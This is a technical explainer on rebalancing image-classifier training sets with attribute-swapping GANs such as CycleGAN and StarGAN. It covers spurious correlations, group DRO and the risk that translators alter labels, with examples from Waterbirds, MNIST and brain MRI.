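# Rebalancing training images with attribute-swapping generators such as StarGAN

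## When a classifier relies on the wrong attribute

An image classifier learns to assign categories from labeled pictures, using whatever visible properties help it reproduce the labels. Some of those properties have nothing to do with the category. Suppose most of the cancerous tissue slides in a training set come from one hospital. Hospitals use different equipment, which gives their slides different shades, so shade helps predict cancer in the training set but not at another hospital.

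One remedy is to add altered images to the training set. An image translation network like StarGAN changes one attribute of an image, such as its color or background, without changing its category. With enough of these images, the category and the misleading attribute are no longer correlated.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Waterbirds is a common test case for such remedies. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

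The label y is what the classifier is meant to predict, here waterbird or landbird. The spurious attribute a, here the background, is a property of the image that correlates with the label in the training data but not where people will use the classifier. A group is all the images that share one label and one attribute value, so Waterbirds has four groups. In *Model Patching*, which introduced the translation-based method CAMEL, Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020) report the size of each group and the test accuracy of a classifier they trained in the ordinary way.

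| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 98.92% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 75.12% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 72.71% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 94.95% |

Background and label agree in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%). In the test set they agree in half the images, because Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. The even split also provides enough images of the rare groups to measure accuracy on them.

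Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. For this classifier it is 72.71%, against an average of 86.31%. The worst group need not be the rarest. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) defines minority groups by their size in the training set and the worst group by its test accuracy. Goel and colleagues trained a second classifier with group DRO, a method explained below. Its worst group was instead landbirds on water, at 83.81%, although the training set has three times as many landbirds on water as waterbirds on land.

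The 86.31% is an average over the evenly split test set. Weighting each group by its share of the training images instead gives the same classifier about 96.8%. Sagawa and colleagues use this second kind of average, and report 97.3% for ordinary training, with 60.0% on the worst group. The two classifiers therefore behave quite similarly, and the gap between 86% and 97% comes from the weighting.

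### Why ordinary training rewards the background

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the 4,795 training images, where each image's loss grows as the classifier's output gets further from the recorded label. Every image has the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the total weight. A classifier that ignored the bird and predicted "waterbird" whenever the background was water would be right on 95% of the training images. On the test set it would be right half the time, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

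A large neural network can go past 95%, however. Sagawa and colleagues trained theirs until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it still reached only 60.0% accuracy on new images from its worst group. It had fitted the rare training images without learning what would generalise to others like them. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trace this to a bias towards solutions that memorise fewer examples. A network that uses the background to classify 95% of the images only has to memorise the other 5%.

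Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) illustrate the mechanism with a small artificial problem in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They gave a simple linear classifier one feature that determines the label, one spurious feature that usually agrees with the label, and 1,200 features of pure noise. They made the spurious feature four times as large as the true one, which makes it faster to learn. The true feature alone would have separated the two classes with an error rate of about one in a hundred billion, but ordinary training produced a classifier that used the spurious feature for the majority of each class and memorised the exceptions using the noise, which differs from one example to the next.

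The severity of this problem depends on the details of training. Idrissi and colleagues brought ordinary training to 85.5% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds by searching widely over training settings and choosing the version with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. That is 25 points above the figure Sagawa and colleagues reported for the same dataset and type of network (a ResNet-50 already trained on a large general image collection). A reported gain of 20 points from a remedy on Waterbirds may therefore partly reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

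### The assumption behind every rebalancing method

Rebalancing can only work if something stays the same between training and use. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, a benchmark of 19 methods, state what that is. For one label and one spurious attribute, their assumption reads

p(y, a, x) = p(y, a) p(x | y, a)

where x is the image. The first factor, p(y, a), is the mix of groups: how often each combination of label and attribute occurs. The second, p(x | y, a), describes what the images of a given group look like. The equation itself is always true, since it is only the definition of conditional probability. The assumption is that p(y, a) alone changes between training and use, while p(x | y, a) stays put.

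The Waterbirds dataset meets this assumption because the same cut-and-paste process produced its training and test images. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training set and 22% of the test set, so the label proportions barely change. The two sets differ in how often each background appears with each type of bird.

If the assumption holds, the 56 training images of waterbirds on land are too few but still representative of those the classifier will classify later. A developer can then correct the mix by drawing the existing images in different proportions, or by learning p(x | y, a) from the training images and producing new ones, which is the approach translators take.

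The assumption fails when the new setting also changes how a given group looks. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner after the training slides were collected. The new slides still belong to the group "cancer, hospital A", but they look different, and no mix of the old images will reproduce them. Image preparation can also change a group's appearance. Sagawa and colleagues crop the edges of each Waterbirds image, whereas Goel and colleagues keep the whole image, which leaves more background in view and makes the task harder. A classifier trained on one version and used on the other would face the same four groups, but their images would look different from those it was trained on.

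A less obvious failure comes from attributes that nobody recorded. Wiles and colleagues' model allows any number of attributes, but reducing it to two leaves the rest hidden in p(x | y, a). "Waterbird", for example, covers gulls, pelicans and grebes. If the training set contains mostly gulls but the classifier is used mostly on pelicans, the appearance of the group "waterbirds on water" has shifted, even though the label and background are the same. Assuming that p(x | y, a) stays the same is therefore a judgement about which properties matter, and it is worth checking against images from where the classifier will be used.

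Attribute values absent from the training set pose a different problem. Slides from a new hospital may satisfy the equation, but the training images contain no information about p(x | y, a) for that hospital, and neither resampling those images nor training a translator on them can supply it.

### Resampling and group DRO

Resampling draws existing images of rare groups more often, without making new ones. Wiles and colleagues draw each image with probability proportional to the weight p(y, a) / p_train(y, a), which is the desired share of the image's group divided by that group's share of the training set. The desired share is often unknown, and researchers usually give every group an equal share. In Waterbirds, each group then supplies a quarter of the draws, so each image of a waterbird on land is drawn 62.5 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. Upweighting and subsampling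 are also used to balance the groups. Upweighting leaves the draws unchanged and scales up the loss on rare images. Subsampling discards images until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds.

Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) changes the objective instead of the draws. It minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss:

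minimise over θ: max over g of the average loss on group g

where θ stands for the classifier's adjustable parameters and g runs over the groups. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At every step it computes the loss on examples from a group, raises that group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and then updates the classifier in proportion to the weight. Resampling fixes its weights in advance from the group sizes; group DRO lets them follow the errors. The method needs the group of every training image, and it needs strong regularisation, meaning restraints that stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly. The reason is simple: once every training image has almost no loss, the worst group has almost none either, and nothing remains to minimise. On Waterbirds group DRO reached 76.9% on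 the worst group with standard settings and 84.6% with a penalty on large parameters ten thousand times the usual strength. Ordinary training under the same heavy penalty fell to 21.3%, because it gave up the rare groups first.

It remains unclear whether resampling or group DRO works better. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for resampling and 91.4% for group DRO. Average accuracy was 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.5% respectively. Idrissi and colleagues found 87.6% for resampling, 89.1% for subsampling and 87.1% for group DRO, and these differences are within their error margins. Later papers sometimes mix the two sets of results. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 87.6% for resampling, which matches the Idrissi result, and 91.4% for group DRO, which matches the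 Sagawa result, error margins included in both cases. The 3.8-point gap therefore reflects a difference in training set-up as well as in method.

All these figures also depend on group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose classifiers by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, worst-group accuracy over their four datasets (two of images, two of text) fell by 17.2 points for resampling and 14.9 for group DRO.

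### The same 56 waterbirds

Resampling shows the classifier waterbirds on land more often, but it doesn't add new images of them. With equal groups, a pass of 4,795 draws includes about 1,200 waterbirds on land, so each of the 56 images appears about 21 times per pass and more than 6,000 times over 300 passes. A network with enough capacity can memorize these 56 images, including the particular trees in them, and learn little that helps it classify new ones.

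The experiments fit this account. Idrissi and colleagues allowed up to 360 passes over Waterbirds, but their best resampling run was the one they stopped after three. Worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined with resampling, but stayed steady through long training with subsampling. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports a sharper decline on two other datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of online comments. Drawing the rarer class more often, to balance labels without regard to the attribute, made worst-group accuracy collapse as training went on. The authors believe the cause is overfitting to the smallest group within the rarer class, though they leave a theoretical explanation to later work.

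Subsampling avoids the repetition but discards 95% of the training set. It still reaches 89.1% on Waterbirds, which weakens the argument that more images are essential, though Idrissi and colleagues ask whether the benchmark is too easy. Neither method can add new images of waterbirds on land, and resampling has nothing to draw from when a training set lacks a group entirely. In the skin cancer images that Goel and colleagues used, 7,420 benign lesions but no malignant ones appear with a coloured bandage.

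The training set contains 1,057 images of waterbirds on water but only 56 of waterbirds on land. If a translator could replace the water with land, it would add about a thousand images to the smaller group, showing birds with different bodies, poses and plumage. Whether those images are useful depends on the translator, and StarGAN and its relatives are trained adversarially.

### Generative adversarial networks

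A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare them to counterfeiters and police. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the real data and not from the generator. Both play for the same quantity:

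V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, taken over real images x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. Each term is at most zero. The first is zero when D outputs 1 for every real image, and the second is zero when D outputs 0 for every generated image. Training adjusts D to maximize V and G to minimize it. G affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing images that D scores highly.

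Training alternates between the two networks:

- Take a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjust D so that it tells them apart a little better.
- Generate a new batch, compute how D's score would respond to small changes in each image, and pass that information back into G, whose parameters then move in the direction that raises the score.

The generator learns about real images only through the discriminator, because it never receives a real image to copy. A poor discriminator therefore leads to a poor generator.

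Goodfellow and colleagues also recommend changing the second step. Early in training, the generated images are so bad that D scores them near 0, and log(1 − D(G(z))) barely changes as they improve. Suppose D gives a generated image a score of 0.01, computed in the usual way by squeezing a raw score into the range from 0 to 1. A small rise in the raw score changes log(1 − D) at a rate of 0.01, but log D at a rate of 0.99. Training G to maximise log D(G(z)) therefore keeps the same goal but makes the signal about a hundred times as strong at that point.

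In theory, the game has one best outcome, in which the generator matches the real data exactly. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator returns p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data(x) is how likely the image is under the real data and p_g(x) is how likely the generator is to produce it. When the generator matches the real data, this equals 1/2 for every image, so the discriminator can do no better than guess at random. The proof that training reaches this outcome assumes that the two functions can be adjusted directly. Real training adjusts the parameters of neural networks, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the convergence results do not apply in that case. One known failure is collapse, in which the generator turns many different inputs into the same image. It can happen when the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator. A translator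 with this fault might put the same patch of forest behind every bird.

An image translator uses the same adversarial training, but its generator receives a real photograph and a target attribute value instead of only random numbers. The loss above is not enough for this task because it rewards only realism. If the generator were given a photo of a gull over the sea and asked to change the background to land, it could return a convincing sparrow in a forest, and the loss would be just as low.

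## Training StarGAN to change one attribute

One way to tie the translated image to the original photograph would be to train on pairs, such as the same gull over the sea and in a forest. The generator would translate one image, and training could compare its output with the other. One could make such pairs for Waterbirds by pasting each bird onto both kinds of background, but they seldom exist for ordinary photographs.

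### CycleGAN and unpaired images

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only two separate sets of images. In Waterbirds these could be the 3,554 training images with a land background and the 1,241 with a water background. CycleGAN trains two generators together. G turns land images into water images, and F does the reverse. Each generator has its own discriminator, which compares the generator's output with real images from the set it is meant to imitate.

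Adversarial training alone would leave the pairing open. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a large enough network could match the inputs to the target images in any order at all, and the discriminator would see the same collection each time. CycleGAN therefore adds a loss for images that do not survive a round trip:

L_cyc = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(x′)) − x′‖₁]

In this loss, x is a land image, x′ is a water image, and ‖·‖₁ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. Cycle consistency means that translating an image and then translating it back recovers the original. If G replaced a particular sparrow with an arbitrary gull, F would have no information about which sparrow to restore, and the loss would be high. Zhu and colleagues give this loss ten times the weight of the adversarial losses.

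They tested each part by removing it. In one task, the generator had to turn street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset into maps marking each pixel as road, car, building and so on. The full method got 58% of pixels right, and the cycle loss alone got 10%. The adversarial loss alone got 53%, even though the generator had collapsed and produced the same map for every photograph. Street scenes are presumably similar enough for one map to be right about half the time. Using the cycle loss in only one direction often caused collapse too, although one of these versions scored slightly higher than the full method in the reverse task of turning maps into photographs.

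CycleGAN works best on colour and texture and had little success with changes of shape. When Zhu and colleagues trained it to turn dogs into cats, it barely altered the dogs. This suggests that the shade of a tissue slide is easier to change than the landscape behind a bird.

### One generator for every attribute value

A CycleGAN generator makes one fixed change, such as land to water. Covering every change among k attribute values takes k(k − 1) generators, so slides from five hospitals would need 20 and photographs from 18 viewing angles would need 306. Each generator also learns from images with only two of the values, even if the dataset contains more.

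*StarGAN* (Choi et al., 2017) uses a single generator, G(x, c), which takes an image x and a target attribute value c. The same network can make a slide from hospital A look like one from hospital B or C, depending on c.

The StarGAN paper compares the model with CycleGAN on 4,824 photographs of 67 people, each making eight facial expressions. The task was to turn a neutral face into any of the other seven expressions. CycleGAN needed 14 networks of 52.6 million parameters each, whereas StarGAN needed 53.2 million parameters in total. StarGAN could also train on about 4,000 images, while each pair of CycleGAN networks could train on only about 1,000.

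Choi and colleagues then ran a separate expression classifier on the translated faces. It failed to recognise the target expression in 2.12% of StarGAN's images and 5.99% of CycleGAN's, compared with 0.45% of real photographs. They take this as evidence of realism, but the classifier checks only for the target expression, so a translated face could pass even if it looked like a different person.

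### One training step

StarGAN's discriminator has two outputs. D_src(x) scores how real an image looks, and D_cls(c | x) is the probability that the image has attribute value c. Suppose a batch includes a gull over the sea. Training then goes as follows:

1. Take 16 training images, each with its recorded attribute value c′, and draw a random target value c for each. For the gull, c′ is water and c might be land.
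2. Run the generator to produce the translated images G(x, c).
3. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates real images from translated ones a little better, and so that it recognises the attribute values of the real ones a little better.
4. After five such updates, adjust the generator once. Translate each image to c, then translate the result back to c′. Move the generator's parameters so that the translated image looks more real and more like value c, and so that the second translation comes closer to the original photograph.

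Each of these adjustments follows from a loss, and each loss rules out a different way for the generator to fail.

**Adversarial loss.** This is the GAN loss from before, with a photograph and a target value in place of the random numbers:

L_adv = E[log D_src(x)] + E[log(1 − D_src(G(x, c)))]

Without the adversarial loss, translated images would not have to look like photographs. The generator could add a faint pattern that makes the discriminator classify the image as "land" without drawing a forest.

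**Attribute-classification loss.** Realism is not enough, because D_src compares translated images with real images of every attribute value. A generator that ignored c and returned the gull over the sea unchanged would produce a perfectly realistic image. It would also pass the round trip perfectly. StarGAN prevents this with a loss on translated images, which trains the generator:

L_cls,fake = E[−log D_cls(c | G(x, c))]

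If the discriminator gives the translated gull a 90% probability of being on land, this loss is about 0.1. If it gives 1%, the loss is about 4.6. These probabilities mean something only if the discriminator knows what land and water look like, so it has its own loss on real images:

L_cls,real = E[−log D_cls(c′ | x)]

Without this second loss, the generator would be trained to satisfy an untrained classifier. Only real images count towards this loss. If translated images also counted, with c as the correct label, the discriminator could lower its loss by learning to classify whatever the generator produced as land.

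**Reconstruction loss.** Neither of the losses above stops the generator from swapping the gull for a sparrow. StarGAN discourages this with a round trip, as CycleGAN does, but uses the same generator in both directions:

L_rec = E[‖x − G(G(x, c), c′)‖₁]

Because c and c′ range over all the attribute values, this one term covers every direction of change. It compares x with the reconstructed image and does not directly limit how far G(x, c) may differ from x. A direct limit would be simpler, but it would also penalise the new background. Zhu and colleagues compared CycleGAN with SimGAN, which uses a limit of that kind. When the two methods turned maps into aerial photographs, people mistook 0.7% of SimGAN's results for real ones, against 26.8% of CycleGAN's.

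The round trip is still an indirect test. For example, the generator may encode faint traces of the waves behind a gull in the forest image, then use them to restore the exact waves.

### The full objectives

The discriminator and the generator each minimise a weighted sum:

L_D = −L_adv + λ_cls L_cls,real

L_G = L_adv + λ_cls L_cls,fake + λ_rec L_rec

Choi and colleagues set λ_cls to 1 and λ_rec to 10 in all their experiments. The adversarial loss has opposite signs in the two sums because the generator is trained to minimize it and the discriminator to maximize it.

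For the actual training they replaced the logarithms in L_adv. Even with the change that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended, the logarithmic loss can misbehave when the discriminator is good, according to Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. StarGAN uses their alternative:

L_adv = E[D_src(x)] − E[D_src(G(x, c))] − λ_gp E[(‖∇D_src(x̂)‖₂ − 1)²]

D_src is now an unbounded score rather than a probability. The first two terms give the difference between the average scores of real and translated images. The discriminator is trained to widen this gap, and the generator is trained to close it.

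With only those two terms, the discriminator could widen the gap without limit by multiplying all its scores by a larger number. The third term, the gradient penalty, prevents this by pushing ‖∇D_src(x̂)‖₂, which measures how steeply the score changes as the pixels change, towards 1. Training applies the penalty to random blends x̂ of a real image and a translated one, because checking every possible image would be impossible. The penalty's weight, λ_gp, is 10.

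If the steepness never exceeds 1, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance between the two collections of images, which is the least work needed to turn one collection into the other, based on how much has to move and how far. Under mild conditions, this distance changes continuously as the generator changes, so the generator can still get a useful signal when its images are easy to tell from real ones. The discriminator is updated five times for each generator update because a better discriminator brings the gap closer to the true distance.

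The main benefit of the new loss is reliability. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs with both losses on small photographs. With the new loss, 189 designs passed a success threshold of 5 on the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality, while 42 did with the standard loss. However, they describe the image quality as comparable for the same design.

### Architecture and training cost

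StarGAN's generator is adapted from CycleGAN's. It receives the target value as extra channels alongside red, green and blue, and each extra channel holds the same number at every pixel. Two layers then shrink a 128 × 128 image to a 32 × 32 grid with 256 numbers at each position. Six residual blocks process this grid, each computing a correction and adding it to its input, and two more layers restore the original size. The grid preserves the picture's layout. Choi and colleagues suspect this is why StarGAN preserved people's identities better than IcGAN, an earlier method that compresses the whole face into a short list of numbers.

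The discriminator halves the image's height and width six times, leaving a 2 × 2 grid. From this it computes a realism score for each position and one set of attribute probabilities for the whole image. The discriminator has no normalisation layers. Gulrajani and colleagues advise against batch normalisation here because it makes each image's score depend on the rest of the batch, whereas the gradient penalty applies to each image separately.

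Choi and colleagues trained StarGAN on about 200,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. They made 20 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.0001 that fell steadily to zero over the last ten. They made 200 passes through the much smaller set of facial expressions. Training at 128 × 128 pixels took about a day on a single NVIDIA Tesla M40 graphics card, while a model for 256 × 256 images took seven days.

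StarGAN can also learn from datasets that record different attributes. The celebrity photographs are labelled with hair colour and age but not expression, and the expression photographs have expression labels but lack the other two. Choi and colleagues add a short code, the mask vector, that marks which dataset's attributes apply, and the discriminator's classification loss covers only the known attributes. Training on both sets gave sharper expressions on the celebrity faces than training on the expression set alone. A developer could use joint training when only a second dataset records the spurious attribute.

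### Settings used for rebalancing

Wiles and colleagues used StarGAN to rebalance training sets in their benchmark. They label the method CycleGAN in their charts, after the generator Goel and colleagues had used, but they switched to StarGAN because their attributes take more than two values. They also changed the weights.

| Setting | Choi and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classification weight | 1 | 1 |
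| Reconstruction weight | 10 | 1 |
| Adversarial weight | 1 | 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001 |
| Residual blocks | 6 (128 pixels) | 5 (64 pixels), 6 (96 pixels) or 9 (256 pixels) |

None of these combinations matches the published proportions. Choi and colleagues weight reconstruction ten times as heavily as classification, while Wiles and colleagues always weight them equally. Their adversarial weight sets the balance between realism and reconstruction. At 0.01, reconstruction counts a hundred times as much as realism, which favours smaller changes. At 10, realism counts ten times as much, and the generator can alter the rest of the picture more freely.

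Wiles and colleagues tried all 12 combinations of four adversarial weights and three learning rates, each with five random seeds. They chose among them by the final classifier's validation accuracy and did not score the translated images. For spurious correlations, the validation images came from the same distribution as the training images, so a translator that left the correlation in place could still score well. A developer who has validation images from the rare groups should use those to choose the settings.

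### StarGAN v2 and varied outputs

StarGAN returns one fixed image for each photograph and target value. Translating the 1,057 waterbirds on water to land gives 1,057 new images, and running the generator again gives the same ones. Real land backgrounds vary much more, since the same gull could stand in front of bamboo or a broadleaf forest, in sun or in shade. Zhu and colleagues note that a generator generally needs some randomness to reproduce the full range of its target images.

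If the generator produces only a narrow range of backgrounds, the problem with resampling could return. The classifier might learn to ignore the few kinds of forest that the generator produces but still rely on real forests that look different. A generator with varied outputs could place each bird in a new setting on every pass through the training set.

*StarGAN v2* (Choi, Uh and colleagues, 2019) made this possible by replacing the target value c with a style code s, a list of 64 numbers that describes one version of that value. The code can come from a mapping network, which turns random numbers into one for the chosen value, so new random numbers give a new forest. It can also come from a style encoder, written Enc below, which extracts it from a reference photograph, so a developer could ask for the forest in a particular picture.

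The discriminator has a separate output for each attribute value, which judges whether an image is a real example of that value. This does the work of the old classification loss. The generator's other losses are:

- **Style reconstruction**, E[‖s − Enc(G(x, s))‖₁]. The encoder must be able to read the style code back from the translated image. Without this loss, the generator could ignore s.
- **Style diversity**, E[‖G(x, s₁) − G(x, s₂)‖₁]. Training maximises this difference between two translations of the same photograph, which pushes the generator to use the full range of styles. Its weight falls to zero over the course of training, to keep training stable.
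- **Cycle consistency**, E[‖x − G(G(x, s), Enc(x))‖₁]. The return trip uses the style code of the original photograph, so the generator knows which water to restore as well as that it should be water.

Choi and colleagues added these changes one at a time on celebrity faces. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. FID fell from 98.4 for the original StarGAN to 13.7 for the finished version, but much of that drop is misleading. The largest step, from 80.5 to 32.3, came when the generator began to produce several outputs per photograph, and Choi and colleagues attribute it simply to the larger number of images in the comparison. Replacing plain random numbers with style codes then lowered FID to 17.1, and adding the diversity loss lowered it to 13.7. Translations of the same photograph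 also differed more from one another after each of these two steps, with a standard measure called LPIPS rising from 0.312 to 0.405 and then to 0.452.

Training took about three days on a single Tesla V100 card at 256 × 256 pixels. Choi and colleagues evaluated the images but did not train classifiers on them, so a benefit for rebalancing is reasonable to expect but was not tested in their work.

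The extra variety also carries a risk, because the style code can capture anything that varies among images with the same attribute value. In translations between male and female faces, hairstyle, makeup and age followed the reference photograph, while pose and identity stayed the same. With animals, the breed followed the reference. If a developer wanted to classify age, and sex was the spurious attribute, this translator would change the age along with the sex, making the image's label wrong.

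### No loss mentions the label

None of these formulas includes the label y. The losses reward images that look real, show the target attribute value and allow the original to be recovered. Suppose a generator swapped waterbirds and landbirds whenever it changed the background. The translated images could look real and have the right backgrounds, and a second swap would bring back the original bird. All of the original StarGAN's losses could be low even though every translated image would have the wrong label.

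Zhu and colleagues saw milder versions of this. Their generator sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings in street scenes, and it often turned daytime paintings into photographs taken at sunset. They reduced the colour changes by adding an identity loss, which also does not use the label. It penalises the generator for altering an image that already belongs to the target set.

Wiles and colleagues give each translated image the label of its original, which assumes that the translation did not change the class. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, warn about the same assumption in medical imaging, where an edit can look realistic and still change something that should stay fixed. The risk is greatest when class and attribute are correlated in the training data, because the losses can then favour changing both.

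## Keeping the label fixed when it is correlated with the attribute

A translator learns from the same biased images it is supposed to correct. A dataset of handwritten digits lets us calculate how strongly this bias makes StarGAN's losses favour changing the label.

Goel and colleagues built the dataset from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. The label is whether the digit is even or odd, and the spurious attribute is whether the image is clean or has an added zigzag. The training set contains 9,900 clean even digits, 100 even digits with a zigzag, 100 clean odd digits and 9,900 odd digits with a zigzag. To rebalance it, a translator would have to add zigzags to even digits and remove them from odd ones. Goel and colleagues used CycleGAN for this, but the counts also show what StarGAN's losses would favour.

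### The attribute classifier uses the label as evidence

The discriminator's attribute classifier, which determines the generator's classification loss, learns from real images. In those images, 99% of odd digits have a zigzag, so the digit label helps to predict the zigzag attribute. The bird classifier has the reverse problem, since the background attribute helps to predict the bird label.

Suppose that a digit's shape reveals whether it is even or odd, but otherwise gives no information about the zigzag. For the best possible classifier, the log-odds of a zigzag are then

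ln [P(zigzag | x) / P(clean | x)] = ln R + ln [P(zigzag | y) / P(clean | y)]

R measures the visible evidence. It is the probability of the marks in the image if there is a zigzag, divided by their probability if there is none. The last term depends only on the label. It is ln(9,900/100) = ln 99, or about 4.6, for an odd digit and about −4.6 for an even one.

When the translator receives a clean 4 and the target "zigzag", its classification loss depends on how clearly it draws the zigzag and on whether the digit is still even.

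| Visible evidence for a zigzag (R) | Loss if the digit stays even | Loss if it becomes odd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The translator can remove almost the entire loss by turning the 4 into a 7 without drawing a zigzag. When the zigzag is unmistakable, changing the digit barely reduces the loss further. The risk of changing the label is therefore greatest for attributes that are hard to see, such as a slight difference in shade between two hospitals' slides. It is also high early in training, before the translator can draw a convincing zigzag.

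The correlation in Waterbirds is weaker, but the same calculation applies. If a translated image gave no visible evidence about its background, the loss for the target "land" would be 2.99 for a waterbird image and 0.05 for a landbird image. But backgrounds fill much of the picture, so the visible evidence should usually be strong.

### A correct translator produces the wrong mix of groups

The adversarial loss creates a separate problem, even when the attribute is easy to see. A perfect translator would always show the target value, never change the digit and produce completely realistic images. Training draws targets at random, so half of the translator's even digits and half of its odd digits would be clean, and the rest would have a zigzag. The discriminator compares this output with real images, which have a very different mix of digits and zigzags.

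| Group | Share of real images | Share of translator's output | Best discriminator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, clean | 49.5% | 25% | 0.66 |
| Even, zigzag | 0.5% | 25% | 0.02 |
| Odd, clean | 0.5% | 25% | 0.02 |
| Odd, zigzag | 49.5% | 25% | 0.66 |

The scores follow from the formula for the best discriminator, which divides the real share by the sum of the real and generated shares. A flawless image of an even digit with a zigzag, the kind of image that rebalancing needs, gets a 2% probability of being real because such images are rare in the training set.

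The Jensen-Shannon divergence puts a single number on the mismatch. With p for the real shares, q for the translator's shares and m for the average of the two, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m) = ½ (0.249) + ½ (0.137) = 0.193

where the sums run over the four groups. The divergence is 0 for identical mixes and at most ln 2, about 0.693. Goel and colleagues include a proof of the standard result that connects it to training: the best discriminator gives the correct answer an average log-probability of JS − ln 2. That is −0.50 here, against −0.69 for pure guessing.

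A translator that always gets the label wrong matches the real data better. Suppose it turns even digits odd and odd digits even whenever it adds or removes a zigzag. Clean even digits become odd digits with a zigzag and vice versa, so the two large groups trade places, as do the two small ones. The output then has exactly the same mix as the real data, and if the images are realistic, the divergence is zero.

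StarGAN's Wasserstein loss measures the mismatch differently, but it is also lowest when the two collections match. For them to match, about half of the correct translator's output would have to move to another group. The generator could achieve this by ignoring some of its targets, but the classification loss penalises that, whereas changing the digit satisfies both losses.

### Why reconstruction is only a partial safeguard

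The reconstruction loss discourages the generator from turning every 4 into the same 7, but it allows each 4 to become a different 7 whose slant or thickness identifies the original.

The penalty also depends on how much of the picture shows the label. Suppose an implementation averages the L1 distance over all pixels, with pixel values from −1 to 1. If a tumour covers 1% of a scan and translating the scan back produces an error of 0.5 at each tumour pixel, those pixels add 0.005 to the average error. At the weight of 10 that Choi and colleagues used, this adds 0.05 to the generator's loss. On data as biased as the digits, removing the tumour could lower the classification loss by as much as 4.6.

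These calculations show which translations give lower losses, but a trained network may not learn them. Adding a line to a 4 is simpler than redrawing it as a 7 from which the 4 can be recovered, and training may converge to the simpler change. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often translators alter the label.

### Translators that add and remove tumours

The clearest experiment comes from medical imaging. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained models to turn one type of brain MRI scan, Flair, into another, T1. The scan type is the attribute and the presence of a tumour is the label. They used synthetic scans, which included the correct T1 version of every Flair image.

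The experiment used 1,700 image slices, half of them with tumours, and 300 were set aside for testing. For CycleGAN, half of the Flair training images always contained tumours, while the share of T1 images with tumours went from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. Two other kinds of model were trained on matched pairs of scans, so the share of images with tumours changed in both scan types together. One was a conditional GAN, whose discriminator receives the original image alongside the translated one, and the other had no discriminator and minimised the pixel difference from the correct T1 image. Training all three kinds of model at each of the 11 steps produced 33 models.

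A separate classifier then checked the translated test images for tumours. With CycleGAN, the share of images classified as having a tumour rose with the share of T1 training images that had one. A CycleGAN trained on healthy T1 images removed tumours, and one trained only on T1 images with tumours added them to images of healthy brains. The conditional GAN gave more stable classifications, though its pixel errors still varied with the share of tumours. The results of the model trained only on pixel differences changed the least.

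The classifier was only 80% accurate on the test set, so the exact rates are uncertain, but comparing the images with the correct T1 scans supports the same conclusion. Cohen and colleagues also show scans that the classifier labelled correctly for all 33 models, even though the tumour faded or grew depending on the training mix. A classifier that outputs only "tumour" or "healthy" would miss these changes.

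The most extreme settings were no harsher than the digit dataset. When half of the Flair images and none of the T1 images have tumours, a translator that kept every tumour would produce a divergence of 0.216, close to StarGAN's 0.193 on the digits.

Cohen and colleagues direct their warning at doctors who might read translated scans, and say they do not want to discourage using such models for data augmentation. But if a translator removed a tumour during rebalancing, the classifier would train on a healthy-looking brain labelled "tumour".

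### Unbalanced attributes and unwanted beards

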